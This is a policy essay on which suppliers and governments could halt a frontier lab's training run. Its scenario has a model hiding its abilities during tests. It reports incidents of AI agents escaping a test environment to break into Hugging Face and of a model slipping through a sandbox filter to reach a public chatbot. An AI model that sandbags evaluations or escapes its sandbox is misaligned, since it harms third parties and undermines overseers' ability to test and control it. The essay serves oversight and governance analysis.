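From early 2027, SpaceX will be able to end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Most of the companies a frontier lab depends on for computing power are less free to withdraw, at least while the lab pays its bills.

Suppose a lab that has never missed a payment starts a 90-day training run on February 1, 2027. On February 20, outside evaluators working at the lab conclude that the run is unsafe because the model has begun to hide its abilities during tests. The lab's managers disagree and continue the run. No law forbids it, and the evaluators can publish a warning but can't stop it.

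Evaluators with this kind of access already exist. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with similar evaluators.

The table applies the five questions about leverage to the lab's suppliers. It assumes that each one provides something the run needs.

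| Party | Right to act? | Trigger | Speed | Substitute | Motive to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Depends on its contract | Security risk, forbidden use or unpaid bill | Minutes | Another cloud, after some weeks | Weak, since it could lose a huge customer |
| Landlord | No | Unpaid rent or another breach | Weeks or months | Few vacant buildings | Weak, since rent repays its loans |
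| Guarantor | No | The tenant's default | Weeks | Another guarantor, at a price | Mixed if it competes with the lab |
| Lender | Only to refuse new loans | The borrower's default | Weeks or months | Other lenders, at higher rates | Only if the danger threatens repayment |
| Chip vendor | Only to refuse new sales | Breach of a software license | Days, with a court order | Other vendors for the next cluster | Weak |
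| Power supplier | No | Unpaid bill, unsafe equipment or grid emergency | Minutes in an emergency | Batteries and generators | None |
| Rival lab renting out chips | Yes, after an initial period | None needed | 90 days | Scarce | Strong, but mostly commercial |

The rival could give notice on February 20, but the notice would expire on May 21, almost three weeks after the run ended. That leaves the cloud provider as the only supplier with a realistic chance of stopping this run.

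### When a model becomes a security risk

Under AWS's standard terms, the provider could suspend the lab if its use of the service posed a security risk to others. In this case, the model has misled its testers but hasn't attacked anyone. The provider would be cutting off one of its largest customers over what the model might do later, and the lab could reasonably reply that safety testing is meant to find this kind of behavior.

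OpenAI's cloud providers had a much clearer reason to act in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards removed. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face reported it.

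A provider with terms like AWS's could probably have suspended OpenAI on those facts, but none is known to have done so, probably because no provider knew in time. A provider that sees bills and hardware data, but not the customer's work, can't easily tell a permitted hacking test from a real attack. By the time the public heard about Hugging Face, the attack was over. Closing OpenAI's account then would have been too late to stop it and might have taken ChatGPT offline.

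So even the supplier that could cut off a lab's computing power fastest depends on the lab, or the lab's victim, to tell it that something has gone wrong. The evaluators in the February case would help, because a warning they published would reach the provider, but they couldn't change the provider's contract.

### Missed payments and predicted harm

For the most part, landlords, guarantors and lenders can now act only over missed payments, not over risk. A cloud provider, however, may respond to an attack, a utility may disconnect dangerous equipment, and a grid operator may cut power to prevent outages elsewhere. SpaceX needs no reason to act once its initial periods end.

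Under these rights, a supplier may act because the lab hasn't paid, because harm is already happening, or because the contract lets it leave. No published contract in the deals described so far lets a supplier stop a run because experts expect the finished model to be dangerous. Most of the contracts are confidential, though, so a negotiated cloud agreement might contain such a clause.

### From a court order to an eviction

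A landlord or lender may still gain a right to intervene if the government acts first. Leases and loans commonly require the lab to obey the law, so a lab that defied a court's order to stop could be in default even if it had paid all its rent. The risk of default might make such an order harder to ignore.

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 could lead to a court order restricting AI training. California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and also asked the court to treat the company's conduct as a public nuisance. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the July incident involved about 700 agents and that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation. If a judge counted each agent as one violation, OpenAI would owe about $1.75 million. That is a very small sum for the company, and an order restricting its training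 would matter far more. In the second suit, EconoTimes reports, nonprofit groups asked a court to bar five AI developers from developing or deploying more capable systems. As of early December, neither suit is known to have produced an order.

Suppose a judge orders the lab in the February case to stop on March 1, and the lab defies the order. The landlord hears about it a week later, and the lease gives the lab 30 days to fix a breach.

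| Step | Earliest date | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the lab to stop | March 1 | The judge requires only better safeguards, or a higher court suspends the order |
| The lab continues | March 1 | The lab obeys, so there is no breach |
| The landlord sends a notice | March 9 | The lease covers only laws about the building, or lets the tenant appeal first |
| The lab's time to fix the breach runs out | April 8 | The lab stops the run and keeps the building |
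| The landlord ends the lease | April 8 | The landlord's lenders object |
| A court removes the lab | Some time after April 8 | The run finishes on May 2 |

The step most likely to end this sequence is the lab's decision whether to obey the court, because a large company rarely defies a court openly. If the lab stops on March 1, the lease has played no part. If it refuses, the judge can fine it every day and punish its managers for contempt of court, starting weeks before the landlord can do anything. The landlord would also have good reason to hesitate. At the New York site that Anthropic uses, Google could drop its guarantee without paying if the landlord ended the lease over a breach of this kind.

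A cloud provider could act much sooner. Standard cloud terms forbid unlawful use, so the provider could suspend the lab the day it learned the lab was defying the court.

Loans could also add pressure through cross-default clauses, which many loan agreements contain. These clauses treat a serious default under one contract as a default under another, so a lab that had borrowed directly from several lenders could face several demands for repayment after defying a single order. The lab's finance director would know this before the lab decided whether to obey, so the clause might deter it even if no lender ever used it. The clause would be a weaker deterrent where a special-purpose vehicle had borrowed the money, because the lenders' conditions mostly bind the vehicle rather than the lab.

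Under the same contracts, a lab can also suffer for obeying the law. If the nonprofits won an order against deploying more capable systems, a lab that complied might lose customers to foreign competitors and miss its rent, which would give its creditors power over it.

### What Anthropic owes whether or not it trains

Many of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay, so the company must pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it. Journalists have published very different totals for these commitments, partly because they counted different things.

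| Amount | When published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | November 2 | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| At least $475 billion | October 26 | Purchases from cloud suppliers, including SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | October | A reported $417 billion deal, plus an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs |
| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
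| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Purchases and leases, including leases on sites that haven't opened |

The $475 billion and $750 billion figures come from *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an account of the October prospectus. They show that the widely quoted range of $542 billion to $567 billion leaves out much of what Anthropic owes for leased chips.

The October range also includes a TPU estimate, which the November total omits. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, which is probably an updated version of that estimate. Subtracting $567 billion from $895.4 billion therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic added in a few weeks. With the estimated payments included, the November figure comes to more than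 $1 trillion.

Nearly a quarter of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that even the firm minimums fall due only as suppliers deliver the capacity. A lab that paused would therefore owe nothing for machines that hadn't arrived.

The cost of a pause depends mostly on its length. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or about $108 million a day. If a training run used a fifth of the company's computing power, leaving its chips idle for six weeks would cost about $900 million, roughly 5% of that quarter's revenue. A one-year pause would be much harder to afford. As of its November 10 filing, Anthropic had $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. A fifth of that is $14 billion, about 20% of its annualized revenue.

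Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned its commitments around a forecast at about the 10th percentile of its range, so that it could still pay if demand was weak. That margin could also help pay for a pause, unless demand was already weak.

### The pauses of 2026

Labs paused training in 2026 despite their bills. On September 20, an OpenAI model that was practicing information searches found a gap in the filter between its test environment and the internet, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

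OpenAI also decided not to resume the run in which this happened, and planned to start a new one with more work on keeping the model to its task. It therefore gave up computing power it had already paid for, which is stronger evidence of restraint than 11 days of waiting.

OpenAI had paused training before. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest run on hold, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That monitoring now adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the work it covers. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

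Anthropic's delay was longer and came before training started. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

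Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. On that view, a lab may worry more about losing ground to competitors than about paying for idle chips. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that the delay didn't alarm investors.

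These cases are evidence against the idea that take-or-pay contracts force a lab to keep training. They are much weaker evidence that a lab could pause for a year, or that an outsider could make an unwilling lab pause. Both labs chose to stop, and no supplier is known to have asked them to. OpenAI also didn't tell the public about its September pause until five days after the incident, so an outside company that wanted to respond would have started late.

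### Moving the chips to customers

During a pause in training, a lab can still use its chips to run finished models for customers, and in 2026 Anthropic had plenty of customers waiting. The $5 billion of short-term computing it bought in the third quarter helped turn an operating profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

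A training pause could cost a lab this short of capacity very little, because it could use the chips reserved for its next model to raise customers' usage limits within days. If the pause lasted, Anthropic could buy less short-term capacity, although it can't give notice under its SpaceX contracts until early 2027. The low cost of pausing may have made the November delay easier to accept.

Tom's Hardware notes that serving users doesn't require thousands of chips to stay closely synchronized. Some training already resembles serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts, so many of the chips spend their time running the model much as they would for a customer.

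Switching works less well in several situations:

- Demand may be weak. A lab that pauses during a fall in AI spending could move its chips to customers and find too few of them.
- Several labs may pause together. They would all offer more capacity to the same customers, and prices would fall.
- A court may restrict deployment as well as training. The lab could then serve only models that the order allowed.
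- The chips may be in the wrong place or under the wrong contract. A lab can't sell capacity to users if its agreement limits those machines to research.

The second of these matters for any law that slows the whole industry. One lab can cover its rent during a pause through sales, but if five labs tried this at once, they would push down the revenue everyone uses to pay rent.

### Putting safety into leases and loans

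If current contracts don't address dangerous training, landlords and lenders could add clauses that do. A clause against "unsafe" training would be nearly useless, because the lab and the landlord would argue over what the word means until the run had finished. A clause requiring a document or an inspection would be easier to apply.

A safety case might serve this purpose. Airlines and nuclear plants already use these organized arguments, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

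A lender could include a clause requiring a current safety case and a statement from independent evaluators that they had reviewed it. The lender could check for the statement without understanding the model, much as a mortgage lender checks that a house is insured. In the February case, the evaluators would withdraw their statement on the 20th and the clause would take effect.

The remedy would need as much thought as the trigger. Ending a lease takes too long and could ruin the lab, so a landlord would rarely do it. A lender might instead withhold the money for the next group of chips until the evaluators were satisfied. That wouldn't stop the current run, but it would give the lab's managers a financial reason to listen to the evaluators.

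Few lenders would voluntarily ask for a safety clause, because it creates another way for the rent to stop. The lab could also choose lenient evaluators or borrow from a lender that didn't ask for the clause. A lab that bought its machines with cash would have no lender to satisfy.

Liability could give a lab's lenders a financial reason to care about its training if the lab might have to pay tens of billions of dollars after a disaster. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns, and its lenders can't lose more than they lent.

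### The case against private vetoes

A supplier with a right to stop dangerous training could also use that right to hold back a competitor. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it. If one of them halted a Claude training run and called it unsafe, outsiders could not easily tell whether the supplier was worried about safety or trying to get ahead, and the supplier might not be sure of its own motives.

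Musk claimed a right to take back Anthropic's computing power if its AI harmed humanity, which Fortune called a "kill-switch clause". Willison assumed that Musk personally would decide what counted as harm, and called the arrangement a new kind of supply chain risk. A lab facing that risk would try to buy from someone else or build its own data centers, so letting suppliers cut off computing power could speed up the move to machines that no outsider controls.

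Most suppliers also know very little about AI safety. A property developer, for example, has no staff who can judge whether a model's odd test results come from deception or from a badly designed test, and even experts disagree about such questions. A landlord might therefore stop a harmless run out of nervousness, or confidently let a dangerous one continue because nothing on the site looked wrong.

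The supplier also wouldn't be accountable to the people affected. It could decline to renew a contract without explaining itself to the public, whereas a government agency normally has to explain its decision, and a court can overturn it. If the supplier wrongly stopped a model that would have helped doctors or defended computer networks, its shareholders might never hear about those lost benefits.

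The main argument for letting cloud providers cut off a lab is speed. The Hugging Face attack lasted two and a half days, and few courts or agencies could have understood it and issued an order in that time. A cloud provider that could see an attack coming from its own machines should be able to cut the connection at once. This supports a narrow emergency power to stop harm already in progress, ideally with a quick review by somebody who doesn't compete with the lab. It does little to support a general power over what labs may train.

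### Duties on whoever runs the cluster

Governments could instead place duties on the operator of any large cluster, whether a cloud provider or a lab using its own machines. Heim and colleagues' 2024 proposal already covered companies that run machines for themselves, but those companies would be monitoring themselves.

A law would first have to identify the operator. At the Ohio campus, SB Energy will probably run the cooling and power while OpenAI runs the servers. The duty to stop a run should fall on the company that controls logins and starts jobs, because it can save the work and halt one model without shutting down everything else. The company running the building could report electricity use, which a regulator could compare with the lab's account.

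OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require security measures from developers, services that host and run AI models, companies that offer those models to the public, and users. These measures could help prevent another Hugging Face attack, but they would not by themselves let anyone forbid a training run that stayed safely inside its data center.

The technology to stop a run on a lab's own cluster already exists. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. No cloud provider could act much faster. Output from OpenAI's most capable research models also stops if Control Room itself fails.

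But the switch belongs to OpenAI. A law could require every large cluster to have a similar system and make the operator use it when a regulator orders it to. Inspectors could test the system without warning. Giving the regulator its own remote switch would remove the lab's ability to refuse, but hackers or a hostile government might get hold of it and stop every American lab at once. Keeping an inspector on site would be slower but safer.

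### A government power to block training

In his November essay, Amodei proposed giving the US government the power to block risky training. This went further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which called for a power to "block or deter the deployment" of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Blocking deployment wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

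In the February case, the evaluators could report to a government agency on the 20th. The agency could order a short halt while it examined their evidence, and the lab could appeal. The order would not require a breach of a lease, and it would apply equally to rented, leased and owned chips.

The agency would need people who could assess a frontier model, and most of those people work for the labs. Embedded evaluators would help if the lab didn't choose them or control what they could report. The law would also need a clear standard of risk, because a vague one could let officials punish a lab for its politics or favor its competitors. Anthropic warned against overly broad regulatory power in its June proposal.

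Officials might also refuse to use the power. Condon reports that President Trump, asked about AI in September, said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The federal government buys services from several labs, and the Justice Department has argued that stopping xAI's gas turbines would threaten national security. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, which would still allow cases like California's.

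He also opposes a general pause, and says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. If Mowshowitz is right, voluntary pauses will come too late or end too soon, and a government's power to block training matters most with labs that consider themselves careful.

Suppliers could still help enforce an order that a lab ignored. The agency could tell a cloud provider to close the account or a utility to disconnect the building, and both could obey without breaking their contracts if the law protected them. Cutting the power would stop every server in the building, including those serving customers. But the utility would need only a valid order and someone at the substation, and wouldn't have to judge whether the model was dangerous.
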